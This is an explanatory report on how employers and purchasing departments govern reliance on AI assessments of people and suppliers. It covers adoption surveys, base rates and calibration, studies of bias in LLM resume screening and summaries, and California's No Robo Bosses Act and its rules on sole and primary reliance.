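# How organisations govern reliance on AI assessments of people and suppliers

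## AI assessments and the decisions they feed

An AI assessment is a summary, rating, ranking, flag or risk score about a person or a supplier, which software infers from data. Employers use them to sort applicants and appraise staff. Purchasing departments use them to vet suppliers, the firms or people that sell or offer to sell goods or services to the organisation. Some organisations build the software themselves, while others buy it from a software vendor.

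In *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?*, Kalff and Simbeck (2026) trace AI assessment from the labour-saving administrative systems of the 1960s and 1970s, through the "HR analytics" of the 2000s, to the generative tools that spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The older systems mostly stored and added up facts, such as days of absence. An assessment adds an inference, such as that an applicant fits the job, an employee may resign or a supplier may fail. The manager who receives it still has to decide what to do. Governance here means the rules for when the manager may act on the assessment, what review must come first, who is accountable for the result and what must be recorded.

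### Four kinds of output

A prose summary condenses a large amount of text into a few paragraphs. The head of recruiting at a digital services company told Kalff and Simbeck that the firm used AI transcripts and automated interview summaries in hiring, which spares interviewers most of their note-taking. Wolters Kluwer's *Where AI delivers value in third-party risk management* (2026) describes software that condenses a supplier's policies, audit findings and financial statements for an analyst. Wolters Kluwer sells software to risk and audit departments, so its article gives a vendor's view of how the work should be done.

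A rating places one case on a scale, whereas a ranking puts several cases in order. An applicant's rating can stay the same whoever else applies, but her rank depends on the other applicants, so she can come first just because the field is weak. A flag marks a case for attention, usually because a score has crossed a threshold. A flag is either on or off, so a supplier that narrowly missed the threshold looks the same as one that missed it by a wide margin. A risk score puts a number or grade on the chance of some unwelcome event. It means little unless the manager knows which event it covers and over what period.

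| Output | About a person | About a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Prose summary | Half a page on what an applicant said in an interview | A digest of a supplier's security policies and accounts |
| Rating or ranking | Applicants in order of how well their CVs match the job | A grade from A to E for delivery and quality |
| Flag | An alert that an agent's calls run far longer than the team's average | A marker on a questionnaire with missing or inconsistent answers |
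| Risk score | The estimated chance that an employee will resign within a year | The estimated chance that a supplier will become insolvent within a year |

These outputs often depend on one another. A risk score passes a threshold and triggers a flag, and a language model then writes a paragraph explaining it. A manager who sees all three on one screen may count them as separate pieces of evidence, although they rest on the same data and the same inference.

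### From raw data to action

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a customer service agent's yearly appraisal draws on whatever her employer records about her work. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, an OECD brief on a survey of managers, lists task completion, working time, working speed, and the content or tone of calls and emails among the things that algorithmic management software monitors. The decision to collect these data is the earliest point at which a human could intervene. In Germany, the works council shares in that decision because the law gives it a say over any technology that can monitor performance.

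Next the system matches the records to the agent. Suppose she spent six weeks on medical leave and the software counts the gap as low output. She or the personnel department could correct this, provided that one of them sees the record. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* describes a lawsuit in which current and former Meta employees allege that the company used keystroke monitoring, dashboards of AI use and algorithmically assisted performance rankings to select people for layoffs. They also allege that the system put people on maternity or disability leave at a disadvantage.

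The tool then weighs the data and produces, for example, a rating of three out of five, a flag for long calls and a draft paragraph. A vendor or an in-house analyst set the weights and the threshold beforehand, and could test or change them. The manager, who becomes involved only at this point, can listen to the long calls, ask the agent about them, compare the rating with what she has seen herself, and rewrite or discard the draft. She may also work in the opposite order, forming her own view and writing the appraisal before AI polishes the wording. *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews* (Dellarocas, 2026) reports that many managers now use AI this way. The finished documents may look much the same in both cases. A senior colleague or a meeting that compares ratings across teams can then change the result before it leads to a pay rise, an improvement plan or a dismissal. The agent's own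 objection usually comes last.

A supplier renewal follows a similar process. Suppose a payroll provider's contract ends in three months. The raw data are the provider's questionnaire answers, certificates, accounts, delivery record and penetration test report (the result of a simulated attack on its systems). Before the tool runs, the buyer can check that its own files describe the supplier correctly. Wolters Kluwer warns that putting a supplier in the wrong category, for instance by location or business importance, makes the analysis unreliable, and that software cannot determine which of several conflicting records is true.

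The tool compares the answers with last year's and with the company's requirements, marks the gaps and writes a summary. Someone has to decide what counts as a gap, so the risk department can intervene again here. An analyst reads the output, judges whether the evidence is sufficient and can ask the provider for a missing document. The contract manager then weighs the risk against the price and the trouble of switching. A budget holder approves or refuses, and the company renews the contract, renews it with conditions or lets it lapse. The provider could contest the assessment at this stage only if someone had told it about the assessment.

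In both cases, the manager gets involved only after people she may never have met have decided which data to collect, how much weight to give each item and where to set the threshold. If she finds the rating odd, she can reject it for that one agent or provider, but she generally cannot fix the process that produced it.

### Assessment and decision

An assessment is a claim about a person or a supplier, such as "this provider's security controls are weak", and evidence can count for or against its truth. A decision, such as not renewing the provider's contract, changes what happens to that person or supplier. It can be wise, lawful or fair, but not true or false. Whether it is wise, lawful or fair depends on matters outside the assessment: what alternatives are on the market, what the contract and the law allow, and how much risk the company is willing to bear.

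The same assessment can therefore support opposite decisions. Wolters Kluwer gives the examples of a supplier that meets every security requirement but has an unacceptable geopolitical exposure, and another whose technical weaknesses a company accepts because replacing it would be riskier. Someone must add a rule ("no interview below 60 points") or a judgement to turn an assessment into a decision. This step is easy to overlook when the organisation has written the rule into the software, because the screen shows a score and a status ("62: proceed") without indicating that the status depends on a rule the organisation chose.

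The distinction between an assessment and a decision blurs further when the assessment determines which cases a person sees. Suppose 400 people apply for a post, a tool ranks them, and the manager interviews the top ten. She reads those ten files carefully and chooses freely among them, so the record correctly shows that a human made the appointment. But the other 390 applicants were rejected on the ranking alone. The same happens in purchasing when a tool scores sixty firms and the buyer invites the top six to bid. It also happens without a ranking when an organisation reads only flagged files, because a supplier with no flag keeps its contract without anyone having looked at its file.

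Early rejection by software seems to be common, though the evidence is thin. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), a notice from an association of accountants in Wisconsin, reports a national survey in which 65% of hiring managers said AI automatically rejects applicants before a human reviews them. This is a percentage of managers, so the share of applicants rejected at this stage remains unknown. It is also unclear how many of the managers were thinking of an inferred score and how many were thinking of a simple filter, such as a required licence.

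An organisation that wants a human to decide has to find out at which stage candidates are eliminated. A rule that requires a manager's signature on every appointment does not cover candidates eliminated before the shortlist.

### How common the tools are

Estimates range from about one firm in seven to almost all firms. Much of the variation comes from differences in what was counted and who was surveyed, and some probably comes from who funded the surveys.

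The most detailed count by researchers comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) draws on telephone interviews with 6,047 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States, conducted between June and August 2024. All worked at firms with 20 or more employees. Algorithmic management is software that fully or partly automates tasks that human managers traditionally did. The interviewers asked about 15 uses: four for instructing workers, seven for monitoring them and four for evaluating them (setting targets, rewarding good performance, sanctioning poor performance and keeping a leaderboard). A firm counted as an adopter if it had at least one of these uses.

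On that definition, 90% of the American managers worked at adopting firms, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. The gap widens for tools that evaluate workers. The OECD brief gives an average of 35% for Europe and 11% for Japan, while the American figure stays around 90%. In the United States, 76% of managers reported that their firms had ten or more of the 15 tools, according to the OECD's *AI and work*, while European firms most often had between three and five. Tools that penalise poor performance were less common than tools that reward good performance, at 14% compared with 23% across all six countries.

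None of these tools has to contain AI. A program that assigns shifts or merely collects data about workers qualifies. The OECD attributes its high totals to the breadth of the definition. The European 35% for evaluation is a better guide to AI assessments of staff than the 79%, but it also includes plain leaderboards, and the list of 15 uses omits recruitment. Other European surveys give very different totals. The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS, 2025) compares a Eurobarometer average of 51.3% with a 2024 survey of enterprises that found algorithmic management in only 14.5% of firms. It advises caution because the surveys differ in wording, in the items they cover and in who answers.

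The figures are lower for AI alone. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) used a nationally representative US Census Bureau survey and found that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32%, because large firms adopt AI more. Firms that used AI applied it most often to sales and marketing (52%), strategy (45%) and IT (41%). Sourcing, the function closest to supplier assessment, was among the least common uses.

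Kalff and Simbeck surveyed 410 German HR managers in February 2025. Performance evaluation, workforce planning and candidate screening were among the uses they mentioned most, but over 20% said their departments used no AI tools. *The State of AI in HR 2026*, from SHRM, the American association of HR professionals, reports that in December 2025, 39% of respondents had AI in their HR function and 27% used it in recruiting. Performance management was not among the four most common areas, the fourth of which was at 14%. SHRM did not weight its data, gives its sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another, and sells AI training to the profession it surveyed, so its percentages are best treated as approximate.

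Official adoption figures also leave out the AI tools that managers use on their own. In the German survey, 183 of the 410 respondents (about 45%) reported using AI tools informally, whatever their employer's policy. A manager who pastes appraisal notes into a chatbot on her own phone gets an AI assessment that her organisation has neither approved nor recorded.

Vendors' surveys report far more use. Resume Builder's *Half of managers use AI to determine who gets promoted and fired*, from a firm that offers CV-writing tools, states that among managers who use AI to manage their teams, 91% use it to assess performance, 64% use it in terminations, and more than 20% often let it make the final decision. These figures cover only managers who already use AI for such work, so they don't represent managers in general. NewsNation's *Managers are using AI to determine raises, promotions, layoffs*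 also points out that the survey doesn't specify what "use" involved, which could range from tidying up the metrics for a review to asking a chatbot whom to fire.

The best-known figures on AI in procurement come from ProcureAbility, a consultancy that serves purchasing departments. Digital Commerce 360's *Procurement teams widely adopt AI but few achieve maturity* (2025) reports that 100% of the procurement leaders ProcureAbility surveyed had implemented AI in some capacity, but only 6% called their organisation advanced. ProcureAbility's 2026 report puts the share using AI at nearly 100%, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Procurement Organizations Not "Fully Ready" to Leverage AI*. "Some capacity" could mean a supplier risk score or help with an email. Given the Census figures, these results probably describe large purchasing departments with an interest in AI, not firms in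 general.

### What the manager gains and cannot see

Managers have reasons to want these tools. In the OECD survey, 60% of those who used them said the quality of their decisions had improved, which they attributed to more information, greater speed and more autonomy, but the survey did not check the decisions. Among SHRM's respondents, 87% saw gains in efficiency, but half saw no improvement in their decision-making. Buyers seem to value speed as well. In a survey cited by Procurement Magazine (2026), the leading benefits of AI-generated supplier risk summaries were fast operational decisions (31%) and faster strategic ones (29%). A tool may also apply the same criteria to every file, which a tired reviewer may not do.

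Managers often cannot see how a tool reached its result. The vendor may keep the method confidential. A statistical model may combine hundreds of variables in a way that has no short explanation, and a language model can produce a fluent paragraph without showing which source document, if any, supports each sentence. In the OECD survey, 27% of managers who used the tools said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and 28% said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision turned out wrong. The 27% figure may well be too low, because managers who have never tried to trace a rating back to its data will not have run into the problem.

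When assessment software gives a manager only a score, the manager cannot explain to an employee why she received three out of five. Nearly 90% of the managers in the OECD survey said their firm had at least one safeguard for such software, most often written guidelines, but the OECD adds that too little is known yet about which safeguards work.

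## What a score or summary can tell a manager

A manager who cannot see how a tool reached a score can still ask how often such scores turn out to be right. This depends on the tool, the cases the organisation runs through it, and what the data leave out.

### What a score is evidence of

A score is direct evidence only about the data that went into it. A payroll provider's late filings show that it missed deadlines. Inferring that it will soon fail is a further step, which somebody should have tested. Validity is the degree to which a score measures or predicts what its users think it does. A "reliability" score computed from clocking-in times, for example, may measure punctuality well but reliability poorly.

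*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) divides validity in hiring into two requirements. Criterion validity means that relevant qualifications affect whom the tool selects. Discriminant validity means that irrelevant features, such as a name or an unrelated hobby, do not affect the selection. A tool may meet one requirement but not the other, for instance if it always selects the better-qualified applicant but uses names to choose between equally qualified ones.

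Some scores also state a probability. Such a score is well calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. For example, among 100 suppliers with a predicted 20% chance of insolvency, about 20 should become insolvent. A tool that reports double the true risk for every supplier is poorly calibrated, even though it ranks them correctly. Many scores, such as a CV rating of 7 out of 10, cannot be checked for calibration because they do not predict a particular event.

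### Ten thousand suppliers

Suppose a company has 10,000 suppliers and 2% of them will fail within a year. That 2% is the base rate, the share of all assessed cases in which the predicted event happens. The company's tool flags 90% of the suppliers that will fail and 5% of the rest.

Of the 200 suppliers that will fail, the tool flags 180 and misses 20. The 20 are false negatives. Of the 9,800 sound suppliers it flags 490, which are false positives. The manager therefore receives 670 flags, of which 180 are right, so a flag means a 27% chance of failure. The vendor could still say truthfully that its tool catches 90% of failures. That figure starts from the suppliers that fail and gives the share with a flag, whereas the manager starts from a flag and needs the share that fail. In general:

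chance of failure given a flag = (b × h) ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, h is the share of failing suppliers that the tool flags, and f is the share of sound suppliers that it flags. With the same tool and a base rate of 10%, the chance rises from 27% to 67%.

| Of 10,000 suppliers | 2% will fail | 10% will fail |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and will fail | 180 | 900 |
| Flagged, but sound (false positives) | 490 | 450 |
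| Not flagged, but will fail (false negatives) | 20 | 100 |
| Not flagged, and sound | 9,310 | 8,550 |
| Chance that a flagged supplier fails | 27% | 67% |
| Chance that an unflagged supplier fails | 0.2% | 1.2% |

The tool is the same in both columns. A vendor that tested it in an industry where one firm in ten fails would find that most of its flags were right, but a buyer in an industry where failure is rarer would get mostly false alarms. Calibration also depends on the failure rate, so probabilities that were correct in the first industry will probably be too high in the second unless someone adjusts them.

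Overall accuracy is an even worse guide when the event is rare. At the 2% base rate, this tool classifies 9,490 of the 10,000 suppliers correctly, or 94.9%. A tool that never flagged any supplier would be useless, yet it would classify 98% of them correctly.

The flag is still useful, because a 27% risk is more than 13 times the base rate. The 670 flagged files include 180 of the suppliers that are going to fail, while 670 files chosen at random would include about 13. The organisation could lower the threshold to catch some of the remaining 20, but this would also produce more false alarms. How many false alarms it should accept depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

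### Accurate on average, wrong about this case

The 27% describes the 670 flagged suppliers as a group. A manager deciding about one of them may have information that the tool did not have, such as that the parent company has just guaranteed the supplier's debts, or that the supplier has just lost its largest customer. These two facts move that supplier's chance well away from 27%, in opposite directions, but the average for the group remains correct.

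The missing fact may be in another file, as with the customer service agent whose medical leave counted as low output. In an example from the National Law Review, software working from timecards flags an employee as chronically absent, but she was on protected leave, which the employer may not hold against her. The tool may be right about nearly everyone else it flags, and a better algorithm working from the same timecards would make the same mistake about her.

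### Whether language models pick the better applicant

An employer rarely learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed, which makes hiring tools hard to test. Castleman and colleagues avoided this problem by creating pairs of CVs in which one was deliberately better. Starting from 186 real job adverts, they used AI to write CVs that met the stated requirements, then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. Nine language models had to choose the stronger CV or abstain.

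When the two CVs differed by one qualification, the models chose correctly in 44% to 93% of pairs, depending on the model and on which AI had written the CVs. When they differed by three, the range was 73% to 99%. Most of the errors were abstentions, which take some of a reviewer's time but do not reject the better applicant. Most models picked a winner in more than 10% of pairs where the applicants were equally qualified and differed only in signals of race or gender, and they sometimes gave an untrue reason, such as better formatting. Accuracy also fell by nine percentage points on average when the researchers used real CVs from an online forum. The one-qualification result, where accuracy was lowest, is probably the most relevant for employers because competitive posts attract many applicants who differ by little.

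A sound assessment should also stay the same when the same qualifications are presented differently. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested this by inventing 102 candidates for 17 occupations and presenting each one's qualifications in five ways: as bullet points, with padding, as paragraphs, in AI-polished prose, and with the jumbled layout that can result when software extracts text from a document. They tested six small open models, which anyone can download and run. The best model scored the stronger candidate higher in 78.1% of pairs, but a change of presentation altered 29.6% of its comparisons. Some of those changes corrected an earlier mistake. Simple keyword-matching programs altered only 4% to 5% of their comparisons, but they put the stronger candidate first less than half the time, so a stable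 score can still be wrong. Chen and Xiao did not test larger commercial models, which may be steadier.

The format in which a model is asked for its assessment also affects how useful the result is. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs and asked for results in six formats, including a pass or fail, a score, a comparison of two CVs and a ranking. Scores generally separated stronger from weaker candidates better than pass or fail did. When a model compared two CVs, their order affected its choice. An organisation can easily check for this by running the same pair in both orders. If the winner changes, the manager has learnt very little about either applicant.

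### Bias between groups

The usual test for group bias keeps the CV constant and changes the name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 14 models with 24,024 pairs each. The one model from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, put applicants with distinctively White names through to a phone interview 2.12 percentage points more often than identical applicants with distinctively Black names. An earlier field experiment had found a smaller gap, 1.6 points, among human recruiters at 108 large American firms. Every later model showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points.

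Smaller tests have mostly found little or no bias from names. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five current models 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients whose files were the same except for the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The candidate listed first in a group of four gained 0.11 places on average, an effect at least comparable to any they measured for race or gender. Roy and colleagues also found little or no bias from names, including Indian surnames associated with caste.

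These results are encouraging about names, but a name only weakly indicates a candidate's group. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports large score penalties in six open models, for women when the job advert used "agentic" wording, which stresses drive and independence, and for non-White candidates when it used coded exclusionary language. A further experiment traced the effect mainly to explicit labels stating the candidate's group. Castleman and colleagues likewise found that models were generally worse at treating equal applicants equally when the applicant's group was revealed by an award or membership, which are common on real CVs, than when only the name suggested it.

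An employer therefore cannot infer that its tool is fair from a name test that finds no bias, and Vohra and Ravikiran warn against reading their own test that way. An employer also cannot rely on an old result, because the direction of the bias reversed between model generations. An audit is evidence about the model version, instructions and output format that the auditor tested.

### Bias towards text written by AI

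Applicants now use language models too, and the choice of model can affect their chances. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models rewrite only the opening summaries of 2,245 CVs that people had written before such tools were common, then asked each model to choose between its own version and the human one. After controlling for writing quality, they report a bias of 67% to 82% across major models. This figure is the difference between how often a model chose its own text and how often it chose the human text, so a bias of 67% corresponds to a model choosing its own text about 84 times in 100. In simulated hiring, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs.

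The models in that experiment saw only the two short summaries, so style carried unusual weight. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary screening in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*. Eleven models wrote cover letters for fifty candidates in each of ten jobs, and nine of them scored the applications, in 414,000 evaluations. When the evaluators saw only the letter, the most favoured writing model gained 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. When they also saw the CV, the largest gain was 0.12. Even so, in the worst pairing of writing tools, about 1.8 of every 25 well-matched candidates lost out to weaker ones purely because of the tool. Letters from two small models that applicants can run free on a laptop did worst.

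Xu and colleagues' most consistent finding was that models favoured AI text over human text. Pagan and colleagues did not make that comparison, so the smaller numbers do not refute it. An applicant who writes her own letter may be at a greater disadvantage than one who uses a chatbot the assessing model does not favour. Xu and colleagues reduced the bias by 17% to 63% when they told the model to ignore who had written the text or pooled its vote with those of smaller models.

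### How summaries go wrong

A summary can leave something out, add something that is not in the source, or repeat a fact without the context needed to understand it. For example, an appraisal summary might describe an employee who took protected leave as "absent for 30 days in the spring", which is true but would mislead any manager who has not seen the leave certificate.

The most detailed evidence on omission comes from social care. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took descriptions of the needs of 617 older people from a London local authority, made a copy of each that changed little more than gendered words such as "Mrs" and "Mr", and had models summarise both versions. Meta's Llama 3 treated men and women alike, but Google's Gemma described men's health problems more often and more bluntly. In one pair of Gemma's summaries, the man's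 listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications". In another, Mr Smith had a "complex medical history", while Mrs Smith was described as an old lady living alone in a town house.

Rickman also looked for invented diagnoses and found only 18 in about 1.6 million checks, so Gemma's main fault was omission. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, examined 1,800 clinical-trial summaries written by three newer models and found that unsupported claims were the main failure. The findings are compatible because Rickman searched for 54 medical terms, while Williams counted any claim that the source did not support. Both tests come from health and care, so the balance of errors may differ in a summary of a supplier's accounts or an applicant's interview.

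Newer or larger models may not fix skewed emphasis in summaries. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) compared summaries of people's accounts of their own lives and found that the summaries emphasised work for Black women and leisure for white women. Larger models did not necessarily do better, and some may have added more bias.

Omissions from a summary are harder for a manager to catch than invented statements. If she doubts a statement, she can look for it in the source, but to find an omission she would have to read the whole file, which the summary was supposed to save her from doing. Spot-checking a summary's sentences will therefore make it seem more reliable than it is, because the check misses omissions.

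### Raters who disagree about the same firm

A manager can often compare several ratings of the same supplier, and they may not match. ESG ratings, for example, grade companies on their environmental, social and governance record. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ESG ratings of six prominent agencies. MIT Sloan gives an average correlation of 0.61 for an earlier version of the study, which covered five agencies, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. At that level, a supplier could easily have a good grade from one agency and a mediocre one from another.

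Berg and colleagues attribute 56% of the disagreement to differences in measurement, as when one agency grades labour practices by staff turnover and another by court cases. Another 38% comes from scope, meaning which topics an agency covers, and 6% from the weight it gives each topic. A buyer who adjusts the weights to suit its own priorities will therefore remove very little of the disagreement. They also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a firm influences its grades in particular categories. Five good category grades from one agency are then weaker evidence than they appear, because they partly repeat a single opinion.

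Analysts had a large part in these ratings, so the disagreement is not peculiar to AI. It comes from trying to grade something that has no agreed measure. A credit rating, by contrast, can later be checked against a definite event, the failure to repay debt. In a later article, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG scores carry information, especially about stock returns. They oppose a standard method because they think it would entrench an imperfect measure and make it easier for firms to manipulate. A buyer with two conflicting grades may learn more by asking what each agency measured than by averaging the grades.

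### The case for using assessments

People often disagree about applicants for reasons that have nothing to do with the applicants. One manager gives almost everybody a four out of five, while another gives that score to almost nobody. A single tool applies the same scale to both managers' teams. In the tests by Pagan and colleagues, each model scored the same application four times, and its scores typically varied by half a point or less on a ten-point scale. The nine models also ranked candidates in nearly the same order, with an average correlation of 0.91 to 0.92. However, the researchers had sorted the candidates by how closely their CVs matched the wording of the job advert, so this is good evidence that the models assess CVs alike but much weaker evidence that they would pick better employees. The experiment did not compare the models with recruiters.

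Coverage is perhaps the stronger argument for using a tool. No purchasing department reads 10,000 supplier files every year, and without a tool most of the 180 failures in the example would come as a surprise. Rickman makes a similar point about care records, which can span decades. Staff cannot read them all, and people have suffered avoidable harm because a worker did not know about an important detail in their file. Even a summary with omissions may be better than leaving the file unread.

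It is fair to compare a model's bias with that of the people who would otherwise decide. Several of the recent models that Gao and colleagues tested showed no significant racial gap, whereas the human recruiters in the earlier field experiment did. An employer that used one of these models instead of those recruiters for the first sift might well treat applicants more equally, at least with respect to their names.

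Consistency is a drawback when the tool is wrong, because a harsh tool affects every team that uses it, while a harsh manager affects only one. Lauren Hicks, a lawyer who represents employers, says in Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (2025) that if a company's past appraisals were harsher on one group, AI that learns from them may repeat the pattern more consistently than a person would. The same article reports that the bank JPMorgan Chase limits that risk by letting managers use an internal chatbot to help with appraisals, but not to assign performance scores or decide promotions.

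## Degrees of reliance and where the law draws lines

JPMorgan Chase limits how far managers can rely on AI by letting a chatbot help write an appraisal but not set the score. Several laws set similar limits, generally allowing employers to use AI assessments but imposing duties once a decision depends heavily enough on one. Each law words this threshold differently, so comparing the laws requires a common scale.

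### Four degrees of reliance

Relying on an assessment means letting it change the decision. Suppose an employer is considering whether to dismiss the customer service agent whose performance the software rated as poor after counting her medical leave as low output.

| Degree | What the manager does with the rating |
|---|---|
| Not consulted | Decides without seeing the rating or anything drawn from it |
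| Considered | Weighs it alongside call recordings, her own observations and the agent's account, any of which could outweigh it |
| Primary reliance | Gives it more weight than anything else, but still judges the case and could decide otherwise |
| Sole reliance | Lets it settle the matter, with no human judgement that could change the outcome |

The degree of reliance on an AI rating can vary between decisions, even when the tool is the same. A manager may consider the rating in one case and follow it without question in the next. Her signature on a decision does not show how much she relied on the rating. If company policy requires her to dismiss everyone rated below two, and she signs the letters without judging the cases, the company is relying solely on the rating. Acting automatically when a rating crosses a threshold is called mechanistic reliance.

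It can be hard to tell whether managers considered a rating or relied primarily on it, because the difference lies in how much weight they gave it. How often they agreed with the tool does not settle this. If they followed its rating in 490 of 500 cases, they may have deferred to the tool, or its ratings may simply have been right. Cases where other evidence contradicted the rating are more informative. If 40 of the 500 files contained strong evidence against the rating and managers still followed it in 38 of them, they probably gave the rating more weight than everything else.

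### California's No Robo Bosses Act

California has written both upper degrees of reliance into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), sets a starting date of 1 July 2027.

The act applies to an "automated decision system", meaning a computational process derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI. The process must issue "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation", assist or replace human discretion, and materially affect people. The act excludes tools such as spam filters, calculators and databases. Private companies, public employers and labour contractors must all comply.

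An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the decision by checking it against the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as a supervisor's evaluation, the personnel file, the employee's work or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the decision, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output, though it could presumably still dismiss the employee on other evidence.

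An employer that relied primarily on the system must also give the employee a separate notice in plain language when it informs her of the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also name a contact and state that the employer may not retaliate against her for using her rights. She can ask for a description of her own data that the system used.

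An employer that merely considers an output has none of these duties. But some prohibitions apply however much an employer relies on the output. No employer may use a system to break employment or civil rights law, to infer an employee's protected status, such as religion or disability, or to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and then take action against them for it.

The corroboration duty is weakened because the reviewer may use the same data as the software. In the agent's case, the reviewer could open the activity log, find six weeks without calls and confirm the low rating. Only the leave certificate would expose the mistake, and the act allows but does not require the reviewer to consult it. A June 2026 draft was stricter. *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of that draft by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a duty to conduct "an independent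 investigation into the decision".

The state's Labor Commissioner can investigate, order temporary relief and issue citations, and public prosecutors can sue. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is small compared with the cost of defending a lawsuit, but a court may also award punitive damages and legal fees. The act does not give employees their own right to sue. National Law Review expects that some may instead try to use the Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees enforce the Labor Code on behalf of themselves and their colleagues.

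Unions and employers can waive the act in a collective agreement if the waiver is explicit and the agreement protects workers from algorithmic management. The act exempts systems that an employer needs to comply with federal law or contracts on aircraft development or on national security, military, space or defence products.

### When reliance becomes "primary"

The act's main duties depend on whether an employer "primarily relies" on an output, but the act does not define that phrase. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Workday, objected to the lack of a definition while the bill was before the legislature. National Law Review predicts that the gap will lead to litigation.

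"Primarily" can be read in at least three ways. If a manager could put numbers on her reasons for dismissing the agent, they might be 40% for the software's rating, 35% for a supervisor's evaluation and 25% for two complaints. She relied primarily on the rating if "primarily" means more than on any other single reason, but not if it means more than on all the other reasons together. On a third reading, reliance is primary if she would not have dismissed the agent without the rating, which could be true even if the rating counted for only 10%. The scale in this section uses the first reading, but a court could adopt another.

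Corroborating a rating can also change how much the employer relies on it. Suppose the rating is the manager's main reason until a reviewer finds three recorded calls in which the agent insulted customers. By the time the manager decides, the recordings may outweigh the rating. The employer could then argue that the rating was only one of the things it considered, so it owes no notice. That would be an odd result, because the notice must state that a human corroborated the output, so lawmakers evidently expected employers to send it after a successful check.

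Once someone shows that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the burden of proof falls on the employer. It must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice. Managers can rarely prove afterwards how much weight they gave a score, so following those rules may be safer in doubtful cases.

The burden clause appears to contain a drafting error. It applies to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision". Deactivation usually means cutting off a platform worker's account, and lawmakers had removed it from the act's main duties. Read literally, the clause might not apply to an ordinary dismissal. But the same sentence later refers to a "disciplinary or termination decision", so a court may well read it as covering dismissals too.

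California's privacy regulations draw the line at sole reliance, which avoids having to measure how much weight a person gave to a system's output. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must understand the output, analyse it together with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. According to the Business Software Alliance, an earlier draft also covered output used as a "key factor" in a human decision. The privacy agency dropped this test, despite warnings that employers could keep a nominal human reviewer while relying heavily on the software.

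These regulations are wider than SB 947 in another respect, since they also cover hiring, pay and promotion. Businesses must comply with them from 1 January 2027. A separate set of civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, covers systems that merely "facilitate" a human decision about employment. They mainly prohibit discrimination, and this prohibition applies even if the manager gave the score little weight.

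### What changed after the 2025 veto

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025) sets out the bill's terms, several of which are missing from the new act.

| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice before use | To workers 30 days before a new tool starts, and to job applicants when they apply | None |
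| Ban on sole reliance | Discipline, termination and deactivation | Discipline and termination |
| Review under primary reliance | A human reviews the output and any other relevant information | A human corroborates the decision |
| If the review finds a fault | No rule against using the output | The employer may not use the output |
| Customer ratings | May not be the only or main input | No restriction |
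| Access to the worker's own data | A copy of the most recent 12 months | A description |

SB 947 is narrower than SB 7 in most respects, but stricter about what happens when a review finds a fault. Under SB 7, an employer could still have used a rating that a reviewer had found misleading.

Some cuts came late. An earlier draft of SB 947, analysed in the California Legislature's *SB 947*, still contained the restriction on customer ratings. Lawmakers also removed a right for workers to sue, the copy of 12 months' data and the references to deactivation, as successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. Dropping contractors and deactivation from the bill matters most to people who work through platforms. Uber and Lyft were among the bill's registered opponents.

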